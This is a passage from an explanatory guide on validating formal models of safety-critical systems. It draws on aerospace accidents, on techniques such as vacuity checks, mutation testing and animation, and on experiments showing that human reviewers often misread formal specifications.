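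Several checks could have caught this. NASA's parachute specialists could have reviewed the model. Engineers could have turned the real IMU faster than its maximum and timed the flag, but nobody tested this after delivery, and the project's test bench had no way to feed motion into the IMU. The software could also have rejected any negative altitude. A drop test that the project cancelled would not have helped, because it was to take place below the speed of sound and the pulsing becomes severe only well above that speed.

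### The 737 MAX: one sensor and a crowded cockpit

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. MCAS took that angle from a single sensor. On 29 October 2018 in Indonesia and on 10 March 2019 in Ethiopia, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control and the aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on the two flights.

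If the sensor was wrong, the design relied on the pilots. According to the aviation magazine Flying, Boeing assumed they would easily recognise an MCAS malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the system that adjusts the tail keeps running without a command. Boeing also expected them to react within seconds. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, found that the crews' actual responses didn't match these assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessments.

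A false angle reading also set off other warnings. HeraldNet's *Safety board* reports that crews faced alerts about unreliable speed and altitude, and that the Ethiopian crew would also have heard a loud recorded voice telling them not to sink. Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, said that nobody had evaluated this combination of warnings in a simulator. She added that, according to years of research, pilots may not respond as designers intend when several alarms go off at once.

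The assumptions about the sensor and the pilots were therefore connected, which matters for any calculation of risk. Let F be a false sensor reading and N a failure of the pilots to respond in time. Then

P(F and N) = P(F) × P(N given F).

A simulator session in which only the trim moves measures how often pilots fail in a quiet cockpit. Suppose they fail once in 100 attempts there, but once in four when a false reading sets off all its other alarms. Using the quiet-cockpit figure would then understate the risk by a factor of 25. (These numbers are invented.)

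Specialists in human performance could have pointed this out. Feeding a false angle reading into a full simulator flown by ordinary airline crews, with every alert it causes, would have tested the two assumptions together. The American regulator's guidance didn't clearly require such a test. It let manufacturers assume how pilots would respond, without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. A reviewer who only checked Boeing's assessment against that guidance could have missed the problem.

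### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots. According to an NTSB note quoted in the forum thread *Airbus A320 software update*, the descent lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably occurred during a switch between two of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons. The thread reports 10 injuries, while Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* cites a CNN report that 15 passengers went to hospital.

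Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. On 28 November it told airlines to replace software version L104 with the earlier L103+ on the affected computers. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reports that most aircraft needed only a quick update from the cockpit, but about 1,000 older ones needed new hardware.

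The cause is less certain than the recall notices suggested. SIDC, the Belgian solar research centre, points out that the sun was producing no burst of high-energy particles at the time, so most experts suspect a cosmic ray. Such particles can change a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a memory cell. If they are right, airlines couldn't have managed the risk by watching solar forecasts, because cosmic rays arrive all the time, unlike solar storms. The SCSC Newsletter (2026), from a British club for safety engineers, reported in May that Airbus had found L104 susceptible to such memory changes and that the NTSB's investigation was still open.

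A safe design has to assume either that memory keeps its contents or that the system catches any corruption before it moves the elevators. Aircraft designers have known for decades that particles alter memory, but it is still unclear why L104 was more vulnerable than L103+. In the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, one contributor considered two explanations but remained puzzled by both. The hardware might be more sensitive, or L104 might take some action in a particular state that L103+ doesn't, and corrupted data could trigger that action. Until the investigators publish an explanation, nobody outside the investigation can say which assumption failed. The obvious test is to deliberately change stored bits in both versions and compare the resulting elevator commands.

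### Errors caught before launch

Accidents are a small and unusual sample of software errors. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of JPL examined a larger sample, 387 errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 209 (54%) were safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Voyager had 87 of them and Galileo had 122.

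Lutz distinguished between faults inside a single software module, faults in the interfaces between parts, and functional faults, in which a module does the wrong thing or omits something it should do. She traced each fault to the human mistake behind it and to the weakness in the development process that had allowed it. The safety-related errors came most often from written requirements that differed from what the system needed and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft, and Mars Polar Lander had both problems.

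This is good evidence that reviewers of safety-critical software should spend much of their time on requirements and interfaces, but it depends on which errors the tests could detect. If the programmer and the tester both believe that the IMU's flag lasts 15 milliseconds, the test passes and the error is not recorded.

*Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, a later study by Lutz and Mikulski, examined requirements for seven spacecraft that changed because of problems after launch. Engineers mostly added new requirements to handle rare events or hardware that had failed or reached its limits. The original requirements had rarely been wrong. In the terms used earlier, W was more often incomplete than false. Lutz and Mikulski's 2004 paper, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, concluded that engineers keep discovering requirements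 for many complex systems after deployment. These studies are more than twenty years old and concern spacecraft, so their proportions may not apply to a modern airliner.

### The limits of accident reports

When an expert notices a false assumption in a meeting, somebody corrects it and there is no accident to investigate. Accident reports therefore can't show how many false assumptions experts catch, which review methods catch most of them, or how many remain in systems that have never failed.

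The Schiaparelli crash shows how easily a bad model can go unnoticed when a mission succeeds. Tolker-Nielsen writes that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed successfully and nobody would have found the other root causes. The parachute model would have been just as wrong, but engineers could have cited the landing as evidence for it. The next mission was to use a model based on the same one.

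Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The JPL board considered 33 ways Mars Polar Lander could have failed, and nothing before the landing distinguished the one that mattered from the rest. Investigators must choose which causes to emphasise, as the Warsaw commission did when it put the crew's decisions first. Reviewers can therefore draw good questions from the five cases, but the cases are a poor basis for estimating how often each kind of error occurs.

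### Questions to ask about the environment

A reviewer should put these questions to someone who knows the real equipment or its users, and ask for a measurement or test record with each answer.

Domain experts can ask over what range an assumption is true and what happens just outside that range. The team behind the Schiaparelli Mars lander had relied on simulations that drew conditions at random, but these were only as reliable as the parachute model they used. The inquiry recommended varying each important parameter by a fixed amount, recording the effect, and then working through the worst conditions the craft might meet. It also suggested stressing the software with a much simpler model, an oscillating force on the parachute line, which would not need to predict the parachute's behavior exactly.

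The reviewer should ask what else could produce a given sensor reading. On Mars Polar Lander, the other source was an unfolding leg. The reviewer should also ask what the software receives when the true value exceeds the sensor's maximum, and which computed values are physically impossible. For example, Tolker-Nielsen points out that an altitude can't be negative and can't fall from 3.7 km to below zero in one second.

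**What happens when the system changes mode?** The way the software switched between landing phases probably caused both Mars landers to fail, and it cost the Warsaw aircraft its spoilers and reversers. The JetBlue aircraft probably pitched down as one computer took over from another. The reviewer should check which old data survive a mode change, and what happens if the trigger for the change comes too early, too late or not at all. The JPL board found that most phases of Mars Polar Lander's descent depended on a single trigger with no backup. If people are on board, the reviewer should also check whether they can override the software.

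The reviewer should ask what people must notice and how quickly. The answer should list every other alarm that the same fault would set off and say who took part in the trials. The reviewer should also read the operating manual, because following its instructions may make another assumption false. At Warsaw, the advice to fly faster in windshear helped keep the shock absorbers from compressing.

**What has changed since this last worked?** The question had a good answer for Mars Polar Lander's parachute, because the design had worked on Mars Pathfinder and the board found that it would open under less severe conditions. It was harder to answer for the mission after Schiaparelli, which was to inherit much of the navigation design but use a different inertial measurement unit. The inquiry recommended asking NASA to check the parachute model with its own tools. The question also applies to software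 updates on unchanged hardware, as the return from software version L104 to L103+ shows.

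## Testing a model before experts judge it

Pilots and parachute specialists have little time, and a new formal model often contains mistakes that non-specialists can find, such as two assumptions that contradict each other. The modelers can find many of these with a computer before any expert sees the model. They should check for contradictions first, because a contradiction makes every later result worthless.

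### Contradictions and unreachable states

Suppose two engineers write the assumptions about the warehouse vehicle. One enters its top speed in metres per second, and the other copies its cruising speed from a brochure in kilometres per hour. The model has no units, so it now contains these two lines:

1. v ≤ 2
2. v = 7

No speed satisfies both lines, so any claim follows from them. Line 2 implies that v is greater than 2, so the statement "v is greater than 2, or the vehicle never hits an obstacle" is true, because only one half of an "or" statement has to be true. But line 1 rules out the first half, so the second half, "the vehicle never hits an obstacle", must be true. The same steps prove that the vehicle always hits one, and a proof assistant would accept both proofs.

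To rule this out, engineers can use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to look for one example in which every assumption is true at once. Such an example proves that the assumptions are consistent. Failing to derive a contradiction is much weaker evidence, because the program may have stopped before finding one.

Contradictions can be much harder to see than a wrong unit. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a theorem about the zeros of a Fresnel integral, a function used in optics, which an AI system had translated into the proof language Lean. The original text lists the zeros by their distance from 0, but the translation assumed a list ordered by real part, smallest first. No such list exists, because some zeros have positive real parts as close to 0 as you like, so none can come first.

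The proof compiled, and AI judges accepted the translation as faithful. Only a review of the proof exposed the contradiction. Mei and Douglas then built an automatic check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the old proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the most likely reason is that the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. This check and some simpler ones raised 12 alarms on 617 statements from research projects. Four pointed to real defects and eight were false. The false alarms are acceptable because the test needs no expert until it raises an alarm.

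*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems and found 398 faults that a computer could certify, including false theorems and contradictory assumptions. Some of the 398 are the same fault in several versions of a collection. One problem assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a sequence, but the definition of "period" let Lean prove the opposite in one step.

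Consistent assumptions can still prevent a model from reaching the states that matter. Engineers should list those states, such as "full speed with an obstacle ahead", and use a model checker to try to prove that the model never reaches each one. They want this proof to fail. When it does, the model checker prints a trace that leads to the state, and an expert can later judge whether the trace is realistic.

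An assumption can also stop the model just before something goes wrong. Suppose the model assumes that nobody is ever within 1 m of the vehicle. If the vehicle drives right up to someone, that person can't move away fast enough to satisfy the assumption, so the model has no next state and the collision never appears. The assumption was meant to restrict people, but it has restricted the vehicle. *FCP* (2026) describes a hardware verification method that searches for such blocking states. An earlier version pooled the assumptions behind separately written properties, and one bad assumption caused all of that version's false assurances. It's safer to check each property using only its own assumptions.

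None of these checks can expose a false assumption that contradicts nothing else, such as the one about how long Schiaparelli's sensor flag lasted.

### Properties that pass because nothing happens

"Every request is eventually answered" is true of a system in which nobody can make a request. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa published a way to detect it. They took a property that had passed, replaced part of it with "true" or "false", and checked it again. For the example, there are two replacements to try:

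- Replace "answered" with "false". The property now requires something impossible after every request, so it can pass only if no request ever occurs.
- Replace "request" with "true". The property now requires that an answer always comes eventually, whether or not anybody asks. If it passes, the requests made no difference to the original result.

Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) quote the Haifa group's finding that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. The group added that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem. The figure comes from one laboratory's work on chips in the 1990s, so it's a good reason to check for vacuous passes, but it doesn't reliably predict the rate for a railway model.

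"Always" also seems too strong for other kinds of system. The rule "if both brake circuits fail, the vehicle cuts its motor" passes vacuously in a model where the circuits can't both fail. That is a fault only if they can both fail in the warehouse, which a brake engineer can quickly determine.

The check is easy to satisfy, because a pass no longer counts as vacuous even if the model allows only one request, in one rare sequence of events.

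### Breaking the model on purpose

A vacuity check changes the property, whereas in mutation testing engineers make a small change to the model and run all the checks again. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* explains that if every property still passes, the properties don't cover some part of the system.

Lowering the warehouse vehicle's braking rate from 2 to 1.5 m/s² lengthens its stopping distance from 1.4 m to about 1.73 m, and the proof fails, as it should. But a controller that keeps the vehicle on its charger still passes, because the engineers forgot to require deliveries.

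Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, tried this on programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write the specification next to the code and a tool checks that the code satisfies it. One program was meant to return the elements that two lists share. Its specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, but didn't require every shared element to be in the result. With a few lines deleted, the program always returned an empty list and still satisfied its specification. Another specification, for adding a value to a search tree, required the result to be a valid tree but didn't require it to contain the new value.

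The researchers made 118,458 altered programs from 794 originals. On average, a program's specification rejected 82% of its altered versions. More than 30,000 passed, so one person spent eight hours examining 284 of them, from 24 files. Of these, 77 revealed five weak specifications and 157 behaved exactly like their original programs. The researchers couldn't classify the other 50.

That is one weak specification for every 241 lines, but four of the five came from programs written by AI models, and the rate may be lower in carefully reviewed industrial code. The method's main drawback is that more than half of the surviving changes had no effect. Amaral and colleagues recommend testing each new component as programmers write it, so that they have fewer survivors to read at a time.

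Mutation can only change what is already in the model. If the model has no pedestrians, there is no line about pedestrians to alter.

### Known cases and the leftpad programs

Engineers should also try cases for which they already know the right answer. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) tests whether a specification accepts the correct output and rejects altered ones. One specification for finding shared elements, which its authors had rated as strong, correctly rejected a list containing a number that wasn't shared but accepted lists that were missing a shared one.

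Past accidents are useful known cases. A model of an A320 landing should allow the right wheels to touch down nine seconds before the left ones, as happened at Warsaw. If the model's assumptions rule out that trace, at least one of them is false. The team should write down the expected result before running the case, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the model produces.

Ordinary inputs can reveal just as much. Leftpad is a small function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length, so columns line up. The writer of Computer Things collects formally verified versions of it. A programmer ran six short texts through four of these "provably correct" programs, using hyphens to pad each text to ten characters. The table shows how many hyphens each program added for four of the texts.

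| Text | Hyphens needed | Java | Haskell | Lean | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "résumé", with each é stored as one symbol | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| "résumé", with each é stored as an e plus an accent | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A treble clef | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| A Hebrew letter with vowel and chant marks | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The programs disagree because they measure length differently. The Unicode standard assigns numbers to characters, and one visible character can be made up of several numbers. Haskell and Lean count these numbers, while Java counts the 16-bit units that store them. The Rust program counted bytes, although the tester could have called it in a way that matched Haskell and Lean. An unverified program that ChatGPT wrote in Swift got all six texts right, because Swift counts characters as readers see them.

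The proofs are still valid. According to Computer Things, they show that the output's length is the larger of the requested length and the original length, under whatever definition of "length" the programmer uses. They don't show that the text lines up on a screen. That property would be much harder to state, because the core Unicode specification is 1,243 pages long and a character's width depends on the font. A Hebrew typesetter could have suggested the case in the last row.

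Known cases can also expose an error in the document the engineers built the model from. Mei and Douglas tested Lean statements by calculating both sides at sample points. In one collection, this check flagged 41 statements that had been labelled correct, and all 41 had real defects, mostly in the original mathematics. One was a bound that was supposed to hold with a single constant C. For the exponential function, this would require |z| ≤ C|z|² for every small z, so C would have to be at least 1,000 at z = 0.001 and 1,000,000 at z = 0.000001. The Lean translation was faithful, so comparing it with the source would not have revealed the mistake.

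Testing a statement at a few sample points gives little evidence about the rest. If the statement is false at only one isolated value, the test will miss the error unless someone happens to choose that value.

### Watching the model run

Animation lets an expert judge a model's behaviour without reading its formulas. A program draws the current state on a screen, and the user chooses what happens next.

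Hansen, Leuschel and colleagues relied heavily on animation in a railway project. On many railways, trackside detectors report whether each section of track is free or occupied. Hybrid Level 3, a concept for the European Train Control System (ETCS), divides these sections into smaller virtual ones and uses radio reports from trains to work out which virtual sections are free. Trains can then follow each other more closely without extra detectors. The system needs information on whether a train is complete, because a lost wagon could be standing on track that appears to be free.

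In *Using a Formal B Model at Runtime in a Demonstration*, Hansen, Leuschel and colleagues turned the concept's written principles into a formal model in B, a language that railway engineers have used for decades. They ran it in ProB, which both animates and model-checks B models. A separate model of the environment tracked each train's actual position, so that the screen could show it beside the position the control system had calculated.

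The team then played through the example scenarios in the written principles and compared the results with the rules in the same document. Together with the modelling itself, this exposed more than 30 problems, including these:

- **An "or" that should have been an "and".** One rule was meant to detect "ghost trains", which occupy track without reporting their position. A trackside detector usually reports a train before the train reports itself, so the rule would have treated ordinary trains entering a free section as ghosts.
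- **A train on track marked free.** The team found a sequence of events that left a train without radio contact on a virtual section that the system considered free. The system could then have given another train permission to enter it.
- **A missing starting value.** ProB reported that a newly registered train had no status for whether it was complete. The team decided to treat it as incomplete until its first position report, which is the safer choice.

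Some of the problems that animation exposed needed a decision from the people responsible for the principles. The document didn't make clear whether a signal from a trackside detector should update a train's position on its own, or only when the train next sent a report. The modellers tried both and chose to wait for the report. Those responsible for the principles later chose the other option, and the modellers came to agree, but the change made the rules inconsistent with the scenarios until a further revision.

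In late 2017 the B model helped control real trains on a British test track. The rules were changing too often for the team to maintain a separate program, so ProB ran the model directly, connected to existing Thales signalling equipment. In one six-minute run it usually responded within 0.14 seconds. Hansen and colleagues recorded every step and could replay the runs in the animator, which helped them analyse defects and choose values for the system's timers.

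Viewers can judge only the sequences that somebody plays, and the simulated environment has its own assumptions. The team noticed one error only in later runs with Thales's train simulator. A model checker could have found it earlier, but the team's environment model never varied the length that trains reported. The team also didn't prove that the system was safe. It wrote that it didn't yet understand the principles well enough to know what such a proof should look like.

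### Checking a flight guidance system's requirements

In *Proving the Shalls* (2006), Miller, Tribble and colleagues checked every requirement for a flight guidance system, which tells the pilot or autopilot how to pitch and roll the aircraft. They started with 281 English sentences, each stating what the system "shall" do. They spent several weeks writing a model of about 160 pages and tried it out in a simulated cockpit. They then translated each sentence into a formula, usually in a few minutes. A model checker could check all 281 formulas against the model in under an hour on an ordinary computer of the time, and it found errors that simulation had missed.

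One requirement was that pressing the heading switch selects heading mode if it isn't already selected. The model checker found two ways for this to fail. A more important event could arrive at the same moment, or the pilot's command could reach the half of the system that was on standby. The team added both exceptions to the requirement.

Simultaneous events caused a class of errors. As many as 21 relevant inputs could change in a single step, which allowed more combinations than any simulator session could cover, and some of those combinations put the model into an unsafe state. The team ranked the events by priority and then checked all the requirements again. The engineers who reviewed the ranking found it easy to follow.

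When a requirement and a model conflict, either can be wrong. Miller and colleagues sometimes corrected the model and sometimes the requirement. Rewriting the requirement is often easier, but it can turn a design fault into required behaviour. Someone who knows the aircraft should therefore approve each change.

For example, the team tried to prove that pressing the flight director switch, which shows or hides the guidance symbols on the pilot's display, always has a visible effect. The proof failed because the system ignored the switch when the symbols were on and the aircraft was flying too fast. The team added this exception to the theorem, and the new proof ran in less than ten seconds. The proof doesn't show whether the switch should have no effect in that situation, so the team would have to ask a pilot.

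## Having domain experts review a model

In experiments, people who read formal statements miss many of the errors in them, and they feel about as sure when they are wrong as when they are right. A pilot asked to check the theorem about the flight director switch could therefore miss an error and still feel sure that the theorem is right. Many papers on formal methods assume that this kind of review works, because every symbol has an exact meaning, but the experiments give that assumption little support.

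### Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 adults on signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "the robot reaches the flag within 20 steps". Each participant saw a map of a simple game of capture the flag and an STL specification that limited what the blue team could do. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win the game for blue, whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether some plan that satisfied it would let blue lose. Participants learned the rules and the notation, practised with feedback, and then judged 30 specifications each.

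Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%, but always answering "valid" would give an expected 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants did fairly well on the valid specifications but were wrong more often than right on those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

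Participants saw the specifications as raw formulas, indented English or decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain their errors. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who knew the field best were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers.

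In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this with active learning, in which people work through examples instead of only reading. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a similar game. This time the only answers were "valid" and "invalid", so guessing would give 50%. One group just read the specifications. The other two also had to draw routes for the robot. Before answering "valid", they had to draw three routes that satisfied the specification and won, and before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these two groups, a program rejected any route that broke the specification.

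| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. All three groups did better than chance and did not differ significantly in accuracy, but drawing routes took about twice as long. The table leaves out eight people who gave up and four who took part in a separate think-aloud session. The rise from 45% to 65% doesn't show that people had improved, because the second experiment offered one fewer answer to choose from. The second experiment found no significant bias towards accepting invalid specifications.

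The routes participants drew suggest why drawing them helped so little. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification. On invalid specifications, people who drew routes correctly were more likely to give the wrong answer. Someone can draw three winning routes and miss a fourth that loses. A better method, used by one participant, was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to be caught.

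Most participants in both experiments were volunteers from the general public, and a minority were formal methods researchers. None had experience of the games they were judging, because the researchers had invented them. Hurley and colleagues say that people who know the task domain would have been more useful participants. The experiments therefore measure how well people work out what a formula permits, not whether a pilot would recognise a false statement about landings.

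### What readers misunderstand

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make in linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler relative of STL with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They questioned students who had taken lectures on LTL and 29 researchers who had used it. When translating formulas into English, the students got about 23% wrong and the researchers 15%. When translating English into LTL, they got 47% and 28% wrong. An expert who reads a formula therefore has an easier job than the modeller who turned the expert's words into that formula.

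Two of the misreadings would matter for the warehouse vehicle:

- **A missing "always".** "If there is an obstacle ahead, the brakes are on at the next step" sounds like a permanent rule. As an LTL formula without "always" in front, it applies only to the first moment, and the vehicle may ignore every later obstacle.
- **"Until".** In LTL, "the motor is on until the vehicle reaches the shelf" means that the vehicle must reach the shelf at some point. Half of the students in one year's course missed this. The formula also allows the motor to stay on afterwards, which an English speaker wouldn't expect. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, use a similar sentence about a robot to show that the meaning of "until" in English depends on what it describes.

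Knowing the subject can make such errors more likely. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996), in *Reasoning about formal software specifications*, found that people reasoning about formal specifications make many of the same faulty inferences they make with everyday language. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter's work also showed that readers fell back on informal reasoning when a specification mentioned real things. For example, a driver reading a formula about brakes may assume it describes how brakes normally work, even when it doesn't.

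A specification's structure also affects how well people understand it. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students near the end of a course on Z, another specification language. The students correctly answered 83% of questions about a single "if … then", but only 66% when one "if … then" contained another.

In the most recent experiment, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions, which are checkable statements about what a function returns. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Experience made no detectable difference.

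The programmers approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so a reviewer's approval is weak evidence of correctness. If half of all assertions are correct, one approval raises the probability that an assertion is correct from 50% to only about 59%.

Adding a plain-English comment didn't help overall. Comments that left out part of the assertion were worse than complete ones, and they made programmers more confident than having no comment. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) seems to contradict this. Its 25 participants, mostly developers, identified concerns at a rate of 40% before reading plain-language explanations of requirements derived from regulations, and 59% afterward. But they saw the same requirements both times, so part of the increase may come from looking twice. The studies also differ in that Kaufman and colleagues had a known right answer for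 every question. A team can give its reviewers explanations, but somebody should check each one against the formula first.

### TCAS II: a notation for aviation experts

The best-known attempt to write a formal model that domain experts could review is the requirements model for TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Nancy Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine wrote the model in the early 1990s for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1994) describes the work.

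The group first wrote the conditions as logical formulas, but reviewers found them hard to read, so it replaced them with tables. For the warehouse vehicle, the condition for braking could look like this:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is moving | T | T |
| The sensor reports an obstacle | T | · |
| Someone has pressed the stop button | · | T |

T means true, F would mean false, and a dot means the row doesn't matter. The vehicle brakes if everything in at least one column holds. An expert can go through the columns one at a time and ask whether a case is missing, without working out how "and" and "or" combine.

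FAA staff and industry representatives reviewed the model as it grew. An industry group had planned to write an English specification alongside it but gave up, and the formal model became the official specification. The reviewers learned the notation and found errors, and their complaints led to changes in the language. In *Designing Specification Languages for Process Control Systems*, Leveson, Heimdahl and Reese (1999) traced many of the model's errors to internal events, which are signals that one part of the model uses to trigger another. The three left internal events out of their next language.

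Automated analysis then found problems that the reviewers had missed. In *Completeness and Consistency in Hierarchical State-Based Requirements*, Heimdahl and Leveson (1996) searched the model for situations where two conflicting rules applied at once or no rule applied. They found both, but the tool also raised some false alarms because it treated related conditions as independent. In *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998) ran a model checker on part of the specification and found further inconsistencies.

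A computer is better than a person at comparing every rule with every other rule, but such a check could not establish how pilots would respond to advice from TCAS II, a collision avoidance system. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS II collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died. An air traffic controller had told one crew to descend while TCAS was issuing an instruction to climb, and the crew descended. Someone who knew how crews in different countries were trained could have questioned the assumption that they would follow TCAS.

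The TCAS II project shows that aviation experts can review a large formal model if the modelers adapt the notation to them. It doesn't show how many errors the experts catch, because nobody compared the notation with a different one or planted errors to see who would find them.

### Judging cases instead of formulas

Reviewers may not need to read the formulas. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with regular expressions, short formulas that describe which pieces of text a program accepts. One group of 50 people with programming experience read four candidate formulas and chose among them. Two other groups of 50 accepted or rejected examples on which the candidates differed, and a program eliminated the candidates that didn't match their answers. One of these two groups could also see the formulas.

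| Task | Reading formulas | Judging examples, formulas shown | Judging examples, formulas hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Judging examples clearly helped with the words and the dates. For times of day, only the group that judged examples without seeing the formulas did significantly better than the readers, and for variable names neither group that judged examples did. The dates are especially relevant to validation because none of the four candidates was right. Most of the readers chose one anyway, while most people who judged examples rejected all four.

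The same approach worked for LTL. Prasad and colleagues found that people who knew essentially no LTL could choose among formulas by judging sequences of events. The median number of judgements ranged from 8 to 13, depending on the problem.

This is compatible with the MIT result that drawing routes didn't help, because the examples were chosen differently. Hurley's participants had to think of their own and could stick to the easy ones. In the Brown experiments, a program picked examples that distinguished one candidate from another. So the modellers should prepare the cases for a review and choose ones where a plausible mistake would change the answer.

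### A review procedure

The steps below combine these results with lessons from past projects. Each step is labeled with the kind of support it has. None of the experiments tested domain experts on a system they knew.

1. **Choose an expert for each assumption (practice only).** A brake engineer can judge the vehicle's braking rate, but a shift supervisor knows more about where people walk. General seniority is a poor substitute for direct knowledge. For Schiaparelli's parachute, the people with that knowledge worked at NASA.

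2. **Ask about concrete situations before showing formulas (some experimental support).** Suppose the modellers can't tell whether the brakes should stay on until the vehicle stops or only until the path is clear. They can ask: "A worker steps in front of the vehicle and straight back out while it is still moving. Should it keep braking?" The two rules give different answers, so the expert's reply rules one of them out. "Is this specification correct?" would give the team much less information.

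3. **Have experts predict the outcome before anyone runs the model (indirect experimental support).** The expert writes down what the vehicle will do and roughly where it will stop, and only then watches the animation. Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. An expert who sees the result first may likewise find it obvious. If the prediction and the model disagree, the team has found something to measure.

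4. **Look for cases that the model forbids but experts have seen (mostly practice).** The modeller takes an assumption, reverses it and asks when that last happened. "Obstacles don't move" becomes "When did something last move into a vehicle's path?", and a supervisor might remember a worker stepping backwards from a shelf. When programmers in a think-aloud study by Kaufman and colleagues judged an assertion to be wrong, they had worked through an example that broke it in 18 of 29 cases. Usually they already suspected the error and used the example to confirm it, so the study doesn't show that asking for such cases uncovers more errors.

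5. **Record dissent (practice only).** The record should name the assumption, the person who doubts it, the reason, and an observation that would settle the matter. A vote would lose this information. One maintenance engineer who has seen a sensor stick is better evidence than four colleagues who haven't.

6. **Keep reviewers independent of the authors and of each other (practice only).** Reviewers should send in written answers before they meet, or the first confident speaker may decide the result. The authors can answer questions, but they shouldn't present the model as a finished design. The specialists who had no concerns about Mars Polar Lander's software had heard about it from the company that built it.

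For the vehicle, one entry in the minutes could read: "The model assumes that an obstacle stays still. The supervisor disagrees, because workers step backwards out of aisle 4 several times a shift. We will film the aisle for a week to settle this. Until then, we will treat the stopping proof as covering only fixed objects." Anyone who reads the proof later can see from this entry what it covers and who disputed the assumption.

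A team can also test its reviewers by planting errors in the model, for example by reusing some of the alterations from mutation testing. If the reviewers find only four of ten planted errors, their lack of objections to the rest of the model is weak evidence that it is correct. Finding all ten is encouraging but not conclusive, because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The team needs to keep a list of the planted errors so that it can remove them all afterwards.

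### When experts share a mistake

Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, the average programmer missed an incorrect assertion 51% of the time. If reviewers made mistakes independently, all three members of a panel would miss an error about 13% of the time (0.51³).

But some errors get past almost everybody. One function was supposed to return the elements that two lists share, each only once. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it rejected some correct results. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. Three reviewers would all miss an error like that about 73% of the time (0.9³), and ten would all miss it about 35% of the time.

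Experts who trained in the same place or read the same manual are likely to share mistakes in this way. The Brown study began after a roboticist made an error while explaining LTL in a talk, and neither the speaker nor an audience that knew some LTL noticed. Programmers also share mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 people at two universities write the same program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the mistakes were independent.

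A panel therefore needs people whose knowledge comes from different sources. Besides the vehicle's designer, the warehouse team could ask a mechanic, a night-shift worker and an engineer from a competing manufacturer. If everyone's belief comes from the same document, as may happen with how long a sensor flag stays set, only testing the device provides independent evidence.

### Getting numbers from experts

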